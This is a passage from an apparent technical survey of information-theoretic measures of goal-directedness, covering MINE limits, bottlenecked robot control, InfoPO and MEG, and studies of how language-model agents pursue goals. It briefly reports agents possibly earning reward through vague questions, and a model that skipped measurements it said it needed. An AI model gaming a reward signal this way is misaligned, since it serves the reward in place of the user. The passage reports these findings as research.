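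*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) explains why MINE is unreliable when the information is large. Very rare shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate the average of exp(F). If one in N shuffled pairs is of this kind, a sample of N has at least a 25% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate is too high. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

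They then prove a limit for all methods. Suppose a method takes N samples, at least 50, and returns a lower bound that is correct 99% of the time for any distribution whatsoever. Then, at least 96% of the time, it returns no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday problem. If a variable has many more than N² equally likely values, N samples will probably contain no repeats. The samples then look the same whether the variable has a few times more values than that or infinitely many, so they can't support a bound much above ln N².

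A million samples can therefore support a lower bound of at most 47 bits, and a bound of 100 bits would require about 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a stricter limit of ln N nats for methods that receive separate samples of real and shuffled pairs, which is 20 bits for a million of each. These limits hardly matter for a robot's choice among four moves, but they matter for a long message or a detailed internal representation.

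Assumptions about the distribution can avoid the limit. McAllester and Stratos also suggest giving up the guarantee and training two models, one to predict x alone and another to predict x from y. The estimate is the difference between their average code lengths. In their synthetic tests, this was more accurate than the lower bounds. But each code length overestimates an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low.

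### Robots that use only task-relevant features

Someone catching a ball can run so that it stays at the same place in their field of view. This takes them to where the ball will land, without having to estimate its speed or the wind. In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020), Pacelli and Majumdar trained simulated robots to find similar shortcuts. Their earlier method, from *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks* (2018), required a mathematical model of the sensor, which is rarely available for a camera.

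In the newer method, one network compresses what the robot observes into a few task-relevant variables, X̃, and a second network chooses actions using only these. Training minimizes

β E[cost] + Σ I(Xₜ;X̃ₜ)

where X is the true state of the robot and its surroundings. Pacelli and Majumdar estimated the information with MINE. Among the policies whose cost was acceptable, they chose the one with the lowest estimate, and compared it with a policy trained only to reduce cost.

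| Test | Trained on cost alone | Task-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping short of lava, accurate sensor (cost) | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| Stopping short of lava, very noisy sensor (cost) | 172.4 | 37.4 |
| Catching a ball, training images (average miss) | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Catching a ball, very noisy images (average miss) | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |
| Grasping a mug, training angles (failures) | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Grasping a mug, any angle (failures) | 18.2% | 13.2% |
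| Grasping a mug, wider range of positions (failures) | 36.7% | 35.8% |

In the lava task, the robot moves along a line with a wall at one end and lava at the other. The task-driven robot learned to go left until it hit the wall, then right to its goal. It doesn't need its starting position for this, because hitting the wall removes any uncertainty about its position. The other robot learned to drive straight to the goal, which is slightly better with an accurate sensor but dangerous with a poor one.

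Pacelli and Majumdar also replaced the brick wall behind the ball with seven other backgrounds. The task-driven robot did better on six, although on three of those it still missed by about 0.8 meters or more. The other robot did better on the seventh, which was red like the original wall. The mug results fit the idea of task relevance, since grasping a nearly round mug depends on its position but very little on its angle.

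These experiments don't show how many bits the tasks require. Pacelli and Majumdar report costs but not the number of bits, and MINE tends to underestimate information, so its estimates wouldn't provide an upper bound. This is also a problem for their robustness theorem, which limits the cost in changed conditions but, as they note, needs an overestimate of the information.

### Charging only for what the agent can't predict

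Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, use an upper bound that takes the agent's own predictions into account. Like InfoBot, their agent pays for the divergence of a noisy signal, z, from a default, but InfoBot's default never changes. In robust predictable control (RPC), another network predicts the next signal from the last signal and action, and the prediction becomes the default:

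cost = log₂ φ(zₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁) − log₂ m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ)

Here φ is the encoder's distribution of signals for the observation s, and m is the prediction. In the InfoBot example, a signal centered on 2 took 2.9 bits. If the agent has predicted a curve centered on 1.9, the same signal takes only 0.007 bits on average. The average number of bits, summed over time, is an upper bound on the directed information from observations to actions.

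Eysenbach and colleagues limited a simulated two-legged walker to 0.3 bits per observation. Their method, RPC, earned a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for a recurrent network with a similar penalty and about 530 for methods with a fixed default. The task was the same for all of them, so the lower returns reflect the methods rather than how much information the walker needs. A return of 3,562 requires at most about 0.3 bits per observation, and a better method might achieve it with fewer.

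The penalty also changed what agents did. In a driving simulation, agents limited to few bits overtook less often and stayed more than 30 meters behind the car in front. Getting within 15 meters would have taken more bits, because the agent would have had to watch the other car closely.

Eysenbach and colleagues then tested the agents under conditions they had not trained for:

- **Missing observations.** When an observation was missing, RPC used its predicted signal instead. It earned more than the other methods when many observations were missing.
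- **Deliberate interference.** The researchers disturbed a four-legged robot in the way that would harm it most. Agents that used 3 or more bits per observation flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.
- **A changed body or floor.** Compressed policies coped better than an uncompressed one when the robot was heavier or had less grip.

The drawback is that policies limited to a few bits often earn less under the conditions they trained in.

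### Theorems about what a task requires

The walker might need far less than 0.3 bits per observation, and only a theorem about the task could rule that out. The simplest such theorem is Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano. Suppose a user has one of 1,024 equally likely intents, and an agent has to pick the right one 90% of the time. The minimum information follows in three steps:

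1. Before the agent learns anything, the uncertainty about the intent is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.
2. For someone who knows only the agent's choice, some uncertainty remains. Whether the choice is right accounts for 0.47 bits. In the 10% of cases where it is wrong, any of the other 1,023 intents could be the right one, which adds at most 0.1 × log₂ 1,023 ≈ 1.00 bit.
3. The choice must therefore carry at least 10 − 0.47 − 1.00 ≈ 8.5 bits about the intent.

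For M intents and an error rate of δ, the minimum is

log₂ M − h(δ) − δ log₂(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The argument applies to any agent, whatever its design. If the user answers only yes-or-no questions, the agent needs at least 8.5 answers on average. Being right half the time requires 4.0 bits, and being right 99% of the time requires 9.8. If the user's first message narrows the intents to 32, the agent needs only 4.0 further bits to be right 90% of the time.

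Majumdar and colleagues extend this to any single decision with a reward between 0 and 1. If the best blind policy earns u on average, an agent that earns v needs at least D(v‖u) bits, the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. With 1,024 intents, u is 1/1,024, and the formula again gives 8.5 bits. For tasks with several steps, they work backward from the last step to compute a ceiling on the reward an agent can earn with a given sensor. Overestimating the sensor's information only raises the ceiling, so it remains valid. In a version of the lava task, a blind policy earns 3.425 out of 5, and their ceiling for a sensor that provides no information is 3.5.

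A result by Eysenbach and colleagues can also provide a minimum. They prove that if an agent uses C nats over a whole task, replacing its observations with its own predictions lowers its expected reward by at most R√(C/2), where R is the highest possible reward. The agent then follows a blind policy, which can't earn more than u, so

C ≥ 2 [(v − u)/R]²

For the bird that finds the full feeder 90% of the time, this gives 0.46 bits, a little below the exact 0.53.

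### Minimums for continuous control

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, prove a bound for systems that move continuously and have no maximum cost. For every positive β,

expected cost ≥ F(β) − I/β

where I is the information from the sensors in nats. F(β) is the lowest value that any blind policy can achieve of

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−β × cost)]

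when the cost depends only on the state. Rearranging the bound gives the minimum information for a target cost. If the bird pays 1 for each wrong choice and is wrong 10% of the time, the best choice of β is ln 9, and the minimum is 0.53 bits.

Majumdar and colleagues calculate the sensor's information for a system without feedback, which can make the bound too weak. A position sensor provides more information about a car that nobody steers, which could end up almost anywhere, than about a well-steered car, which stays near its route. Pacelli and Theodorou therefore solve for the cost and the information together. To achieve a low cost, the car must stay near its route, but this reduces the information the sensor can provide and so limits how low the cost can be.

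They tested this on a simple linear system whose lowest possible cost is known. The bound reached more than half of that cost when the sensor's typical error was about 2, and more than 80% when it was about 10. They also simulated a car following a figure eight at constant speed. With an accurate sensor, the bound was about 10% of a practical controller's cost, but without the adjustment for steering it was negative and therefore uninformative. The car's bound is not fully certified because it uses a constant that Pacelli and Theodorou estimated from samples.

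### Rewarding a language model for using feedback

The 1,024 intents resemble the situation of a language-model agent that receives a vague request, such as to book a flight next week. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, trained agents to ask for the missing details by rewarding feedback that changes what the agent does next. After each reply, they calculate how probable the agent's next message is given the real reply, and how probable it would have been if the reply had been "No information found." The reward for the turn is

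r = (1/L) Σ ln [π(token|history, reply) / π(token|history, placeholder)]

summed over the L tokens of the next message.

The agent makes five attempts at each task, and training also favors the attempts with the best outcomes. Early in training, all five attempts had the same outcome in 31% to 81% of cases, and the agent could learn nothing from the outcomes in those cases. InfoPO gives the information reward more weight in such cases and less when the outcomes differ.

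Kong and colleagues use Fano's inequality to argue that an agent must collect a minimum total of this reward to succeed, which would be 8.5 bits in the example. Their proof uses the mutual information between each reply and the next message, given the conversation so far. In training, they instead compute an average per token, so 8.5 bits in a 20-token message would count as only 0.43. They also compare the real reply with a placeholder rather than with the average over possible replies, which tends to raise the figure.

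The theorem also fails when an agent saves information for later. Suppose one reply gives the agent 5 bits of a 10-bit intent, the agent asks the same second question regardless of that reply, and the next reply gives it the other 5 bits. The agent then names the intent correctly every time. The first reply had no effect on the next message, so the total is 5 bits, although the agent needed 10. Directed information gives the right total because it counts the effect of all earlier replies on each message. InfoPO would give the agent no credit for its first question.

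Kong and colleagues trained two open models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on planning, programming and customer-service tasks with simulated users. The table gives averages over 13 scores, some of which are not success rates.

| Training | 7-billion model | 4-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best other reinforcement learning method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
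| Information reward alone | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The 7-billion-parameter model completed 42.6% of programming tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best other method. The gain was smaller on retail customer-service tasks, where it completed 18.8% compared with 17.5%. The information reward alone helped little, because an agent can respond strongly to feedback without doing what the user wants.

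Kong and colleagues also checked whether agents were collecting the reward by asking vague questions that invite long replies. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% asked for a specific detail the task required, such as an order number, and 12% were general questions. When the weight on the information reward no longer depended on the outcomes, the share of specific questions fell to 32%, the share of general questions rose to 31%, and the average conversation grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

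## Whether information cost can grade goal-directedness

Language models rewarded only for responding to feedback improved little or not at all at serving their users. Using information therefore differs from pursuing a goal, so a scale that measures goal-directedness in bits has to specify which bits count. The cases discussed so far suggest three candidates.

Relevant information at the highest level of reward is the fewest bits with which any agent could fully achieve the goal. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how a particular agent works, so a theorem can establish its value. If that value is above zero, an agent can't fully achieve the goal by following a fixed habit and must respond to its circumstances.

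The information used, I(S;A), is a property of the agent rather than the task, so an observer can estimate it without knowing the goal. This helps if the observer is trying to find out what the goal is. I(S;A) also reflects flexibility. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) describes goal-directed agents as flexible because they reach the goal from many starting points and get around obstacles, which usually requires actions that depend on the situation.

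We can call information useful if it improves an agent's results over a blind policy. The amount of useful information is the smallest I(S;A) of any policy that earns as much as the agent does, so it is zero if a blind policy could earn that much. The person who pressed the right keys for two pictures and swapped the keys for the other two used 2 bits, but only 0.21 bits were useful. This scale has the advantage of excluding both wasted bits and bits that the task requires but the agent doesn't use.

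### Five test systems

The table gives the three quantities, in bits per decision, for some simple systems. The first bird flies at a different speed for each of its lamp's 1,024 equally likely shades, but it always flies left, whichever feeder is full.

| System | Relevant information | Information used | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker that always steps right, toward a fixed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
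| Walker with a memorized route through one maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird that matches its speed to the lamp's shade | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Bird that always flies to the empty feeder | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thermostat in a room that is too cold half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relevant information measures only the task, so it is 1 bit for both birds, as it would be for a bird that always found the food.

The amount of information an agent uses does grade the agent, but it ranks the bird with the pointless speeds far above everything else. It can also penalize planning. Van Dijk and Polani's agent that looked ahead to easier ground used less information than the one that didn't, and did just as well. If anything, the one that looked ahead was more goal-directed.

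Useful information avoids both errors. It is zero for both birds, and it is the same for van Dijk and Polani's two agents because they earn the same reward. But it is also zero for the walker that always steps right, which reaches its goal every time. Polani and colleagues think relevant information should vanish when one action is best in every state. That makes sense for measuring what an agent needs to know, but it means that an agent with such an easy goal always scores zero. Even on a task that requires some information, the task limits the score. A chess grandmaster who turns on the light whenever a room is dark can score no higher than a light sensor that does the same. Useful information therefore grades the agent and the task together, and a low score could reflect either a simple agent or an easy task.

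The memorized route contains 10 bits, but it scores zero because the table leaves them out. A walker that follows painted arrows through the same maze uses 1 bit at each junction, but none of it is useful, because a blind policy could follow the same route. An experimenter can tell the two walkers apart only by changing the maze. If coin tosses set a new maze before every journey, the arrow-follower's useful information rises to 10 bits per journey, while the walker with the memorized route gets through only once in 1,024 journeys.

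The thermostat passes on all three scales, but its score depends heavily on its circumstances. If the room is too cold only 10% of the time, it scores 0.47 bits. A thermostat that chooses among 64 heat levels, each best for one of 64 equally likely outdoor temperatures, scores 6 bits, though it is hardly six times as goal-directed as one that scores 1 bit.

Useful bits can't be counted until someone specifies the goal. A bird that always flies to the empty feeder scores zero if its goal is to eat, but a perfect 1 bit if its goal is to avoid food.

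### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming a particular goal improves prediction.

To calculate it, an analyst first draws a causal model of the situation and marks which variables are the agent's decisions. The analyst then proposes a utility function, U, that the agent might be maximizing. Real agents make mistakes, so assuming perfect play would predict them badly. For every level of utility that is attainable, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it, which assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. For a single decision, these policies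 have the same form as the colony's, with random play as the default:

π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(βU(s,a))

Here β can also be negative, which describes an agent that tries to get as little as possible. MEG compares the best of these predictions with a random guess:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ log₂ (π_β(a|s) / π_random(a|s))]

The average is over the agent's actual behavior, and the sum is over its decisions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behavior also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit.

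For a longer task, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any value of β.
2. Compute the value of each action by working backward from the end of the task, using a soft maximum in place of the true maximum.
3. Choose actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q is the value from step 2.
4. Subtract this model's expected utility from the agent's, and add a multiple of the difference to β.
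5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until β settles, then compute the score.

The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.6. The algorithm starts at β = 0, where the model's expected utility is zero, and at each step increases β by the full difference between the mouse's expected utility and the model's. The successive values of β are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, approaching ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Prediction quality has a single peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower one.

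If the goal is unknown, the analyst can search a whole class of utility functions, such as those a neural network can represent, and take the highest score. The algorithm adjusts the network and β together. This search can miss the highest score, so its result is only a lower bound on that score.

### What MacDermott and colleagues prove and find

Multiplying the utility function by a constant or shifting it doesn't change MEG. Simpler methods that fix β lack this property. With β = 1, the model predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese 88% of the time. Doubling the value of cheese raises this to 98%, so a mouse that always gets the cheese would seem more goal-directed. MEG avoids this by halving β when utility doubles.

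The score is zero for random behavior and for any goal that the agent can't affect. It is highest, at log₂ of the number of actions per decision, when the agent always takes the single best action. An agent that always takes the single worst action scores just as high, because its behavior is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than random.

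They also prove a result about intermediate goals. Suppose a gardener can affect the harvest only through the health of the seedlings. If the utility functions are unknown, the gardener's score is at least as high for the seedlings as for the harvest. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal before the harvest.

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid of 4 by 10 cells with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, while wind sometimes blows it toward the cliff. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other cell −1. They made the task easier by extending the goal from one cell to as many as four along the top and side, and scored an optimal policy for each version. The table gives the scores in nats.

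| Length of goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward falls by about half as the goal becomes easier, although every policy is optimal. MEG therefore also depends on the task's difficulty. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal cells, so a narrower goal that includes only those cells predicts its behavior better. In the first row, the search should have found a score at least as high as the one for the actual reward, so it probably missed the best utility function.

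In another experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. With one random move in ten, the score for the actual reward was 2.4 nats, and with one in two it was 0.20. If an agent with four moves makes one move in ten at random, its divergence from random play falls by only about a quarter, from 2 bits per move to 1.5. The larger drop in MEG probably comes from the cliff. In the model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but this agent moves at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The search for an unknown utility function still gave a score of 26.1 nats.

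### MEG and relevant information compared by hand

Suppose an agent has two actions and always takes the better one, and "right" is better in some share of the states.

| States where "right" is best | Relevant information | MEG per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The difference comes from the default policy, which for MEG is random play. No model can predict an agent better than the agent's own probabilities do, so for a single decision, MEG is at most the information the agent uses plus the divergence of its average policy from random play. In the top row, the agent uses no information, so the whole bit comes from its constant preference for "right".

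On the five test systems, MEG is 1 bit per decision for the walker that always steps right, the memorized route, the thermostat and the bird that never eats. It is zero for the bird that matches its speed to the lamp when the goal is eating. Unlike useful information, MEG thus gives credit for achieving an easy goal by habit.

But MEG also gives positive scores to things that merely happen to go the right way. A toy car that can only roll to the right scores 1 bit per step for the goal of getting to the right if the analyst lists "left" as a possible action, and 10 bits if the analyst lists 1,024 actions. Useful information is zero in both cases. A high MEG score is evidence that behavior is not random, but a simple mechanism can be just as regular as an agent.

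Orseau, McGill and Legg (*Agents and Devices*, 2018) therefore compare two explanations of a system's behavior instead of comparing one with chance. In one, the system is a "device" that follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an "agent" that optimizes some function. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each from behavior alone, and illustrate the method with objects moving on a grid. If shorter descriptions have higher prior probabilities, the toy car would probably count as a device, because "roll right" is shorter than any description of a goal and how to reach it.

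### Allowing for limited ability

An agent can also score low because it lacks ability, however hard it tries. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(reward earned − reward of random play) / (reward within the agent's ability − reward of random play)

A bird that finds the full feeder nine times in ten eats nine seeds on average, and one that chooses at random eats five. If the first bird can see the lamp perfectly, it scores (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. If its eyesight allows only 90% accuracy, it scores 1, because nine seeds is the most it can average. A bird that sees perfectly and always flies to the empty feeder scores −1.

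Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower using two of them. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimeters high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. To find out what each model could do, the researchers also gave it a separate task of estimating a block's height, then simulated the towers it would build with estimates of that quality.

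Every model took significantly fewer measurements when the estimate was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built a tower that was not the best possible. Averaging four times as many measurements halves the typical error, which adds about 1 bit of information about a block's height. The models did not collect this extra information even though they could use it.

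The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short, and taking few measurements could serve that goal.

### Whether any measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They start with cases where purposeful and random behavior look the same. A mouse may want cheese where there is none. A stone that wanted cheese couldn't move toward it. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes.

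MEG is zero in all of these cases because the agent can't affect the outcome, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may settle some of them. The black hole case is less clear. If a causal model counts falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes, and the goal is unknown, a mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit, because a utility function that ranks falling in from the left higher predicts its behavior perfectly.

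Their objection about the content of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. If these goals all call for the same moves, MEG and every count of bits give them the same score. An experimenter can separate two of them by offering, say, bread as well as cheese, but some more detailed goal will always fit the new results too.

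Other agents' goals pose a further problem. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects in turn. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the required calculations grow exponentially, so measures designed for a single agent may not extend to realistic settings.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This shows that raw weights are hard to interpret, but it doesn't rule out that the networks contain some trace of their tasks. Running each network on a few examples would presumably reveal which task it had learned.

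Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Anyone who measures agency has to decide where the system ends, which variables count as causes, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a utility function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior.

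The usual reply is that a measure can be relative to a stated goal and still be a proper measure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this point about formal measures such as MEG, in which the objectives the analyst is considering are explicit. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) draws a comparison with information, which depends on a prior, and energy, which depends on a frame of reference. Two analysts who agree on the goal, the states, the actions and their probabilities will calculate the same number of bits. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) likewise gives exact conditions for interpreting a system as having beliefs and goals, without requiring a single correct interpretation.

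This reply counters the charge that such measures are arbitrary, but it gives up the idea of a single scale for all systems. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions fit. The remaining dispute is over how much the results change when the assumptions do.

### How the analyst's choices change the score

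Whether a system shows any goal-directedness can depend on where its boundary is drawn. Samengo equates goal-directed behavior with a fall in entropy and gives the example of Maxwell's demon, which guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only to the left. If there are 1,000 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, the uncertainty about their sides falls from 1,000 bits to zero, as if the gas were trying to gather on the left. But the demon's memory now holds those 1,000 bits, so the total entropy of the gas and the demon hasn't changed.

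Under Samengo's criterion, a cup of coffee that cools to room temperature from any starting temperature is also goal-directed. Comparing a system with a blind policy, as in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, excludes such cases, because the coffee would cool even if no information reached it.

The list of actions matters most for MEG, as the toy car showed. Mutual information totals depend more on how often the agent decides. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold or warm enough, and changes at most once an hour. A thermostat that decides every minute uses 60 times as many bits per hour as one that decides every hour, if we count each decision separately. Directed information removes most of the difference, because the previous action usually predicts the next one.

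A ranking by information cost can reverse when the probabilities of the states change. Suppose one alarm responds perfectly to smoke and another to burglars. In a building with smoke on 10% of days and burglars on 1%, the smoke alarm uses 0.47 bits a day and the burglar alarm 0.08. If the rates are swapped, the burglar alarm ranks higher, although neither device has changed. MEG has a related weakness. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps lead to different parts of the environment.

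MEG for an unknown goal is the highest score for any goal on a list of possible goals, so adding goals to the list can raise the score but never lower it. If the list includes goals about the agent's own actions, every agent that acts predictably gets the highest possible score, which is why MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes. Goal information, by contrast, is zero if the list contains only one goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that when an agent acts deterministically, all the information its choices add to the course of events is information about its goal. Such an agent's choices therefore add no information when only one goal is possible.

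### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioral tests with an attempt to read a model's internal states. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. The model could always see the whole map.

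The study measured the share of moves that were optimal, the entropy of the model's choices, and how far those choices diverged from optimal play. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Every move was optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always moving down and to the right.

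Other tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

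To study what the model represented internally, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. The probes identified about 70% of cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions. After the model reasoned about its next move, the map was harder to recover, but the move was easier to predict. A probe predicted it correctly 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing.

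Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's wrong moves against the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of them would have been right if that map were accurate. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But in an open area, two of the four moves often lead toward the goal, so even a random move would often be right on a slightly wrong map. The 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens. In the densest mazes, where fewer moves are right by chance, the share was 37.4%.

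The link between the probes and the model's behavior is also uncertain. The researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing them in a single layer at the positions the probes read had no effect.

### What a count of bits would add

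The share of correct moves implies a minimum amount of information that the model uses, but not the exact amount. In a maze without loops, only one move is correct in each cell. If the four moves are correct equally often, a model with 66.6% accuracy uses at least 0.55 bits per move by Fano's inequality, while perfect accuracy requires 2 bits. In an open grid, where two moves are often correct, perfect accuracy can require much less than 2 bits.

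This minimum combines information about the goal with information about the walls. To separate them, researchers could keep the walls and the model's position the same, move the goal, and record how the model's choice of move changes. That would give I(G;A|S), the goal information the model uses in that cell. A model that kept walking down a corridor regardless of the goal would use no goal information there, even if it often went the right way.

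The estimate would require many runs. Arghal and colleagues found that after reasoning, the model assigns its chosen move a probability close to 1, which no longer reflects its uncertainty. They therefore estimated its policy by counting moves over repeated runs. With ten goal positions and ten runs for each, counting would overestimate the information by up to about 0.2 bits, which could hide a weak response to the goal.

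The useless key is a real example of information that doesn't improve results. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two equal routes contains the key, and the model takes that route 67% of the time. Its choice then carries about 0.09 bits of information about the key's location. Repeating the experiment with the goal in place of the key would show how much more strongly the model responds to the goal than to the key.

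Measuring information in bits would also let researchers compare how much a model represents with how much it uses. Placing the goal within two cells of its true position on a 15-by-15 grid takes roughly 4 bits, but no single move can carry more than 2, and most moves need fewer. A probe that recovers the goal's position measures the information available inside the model, but finding out how much of that information affects the model's actions requires changing the goal and observing the moves.
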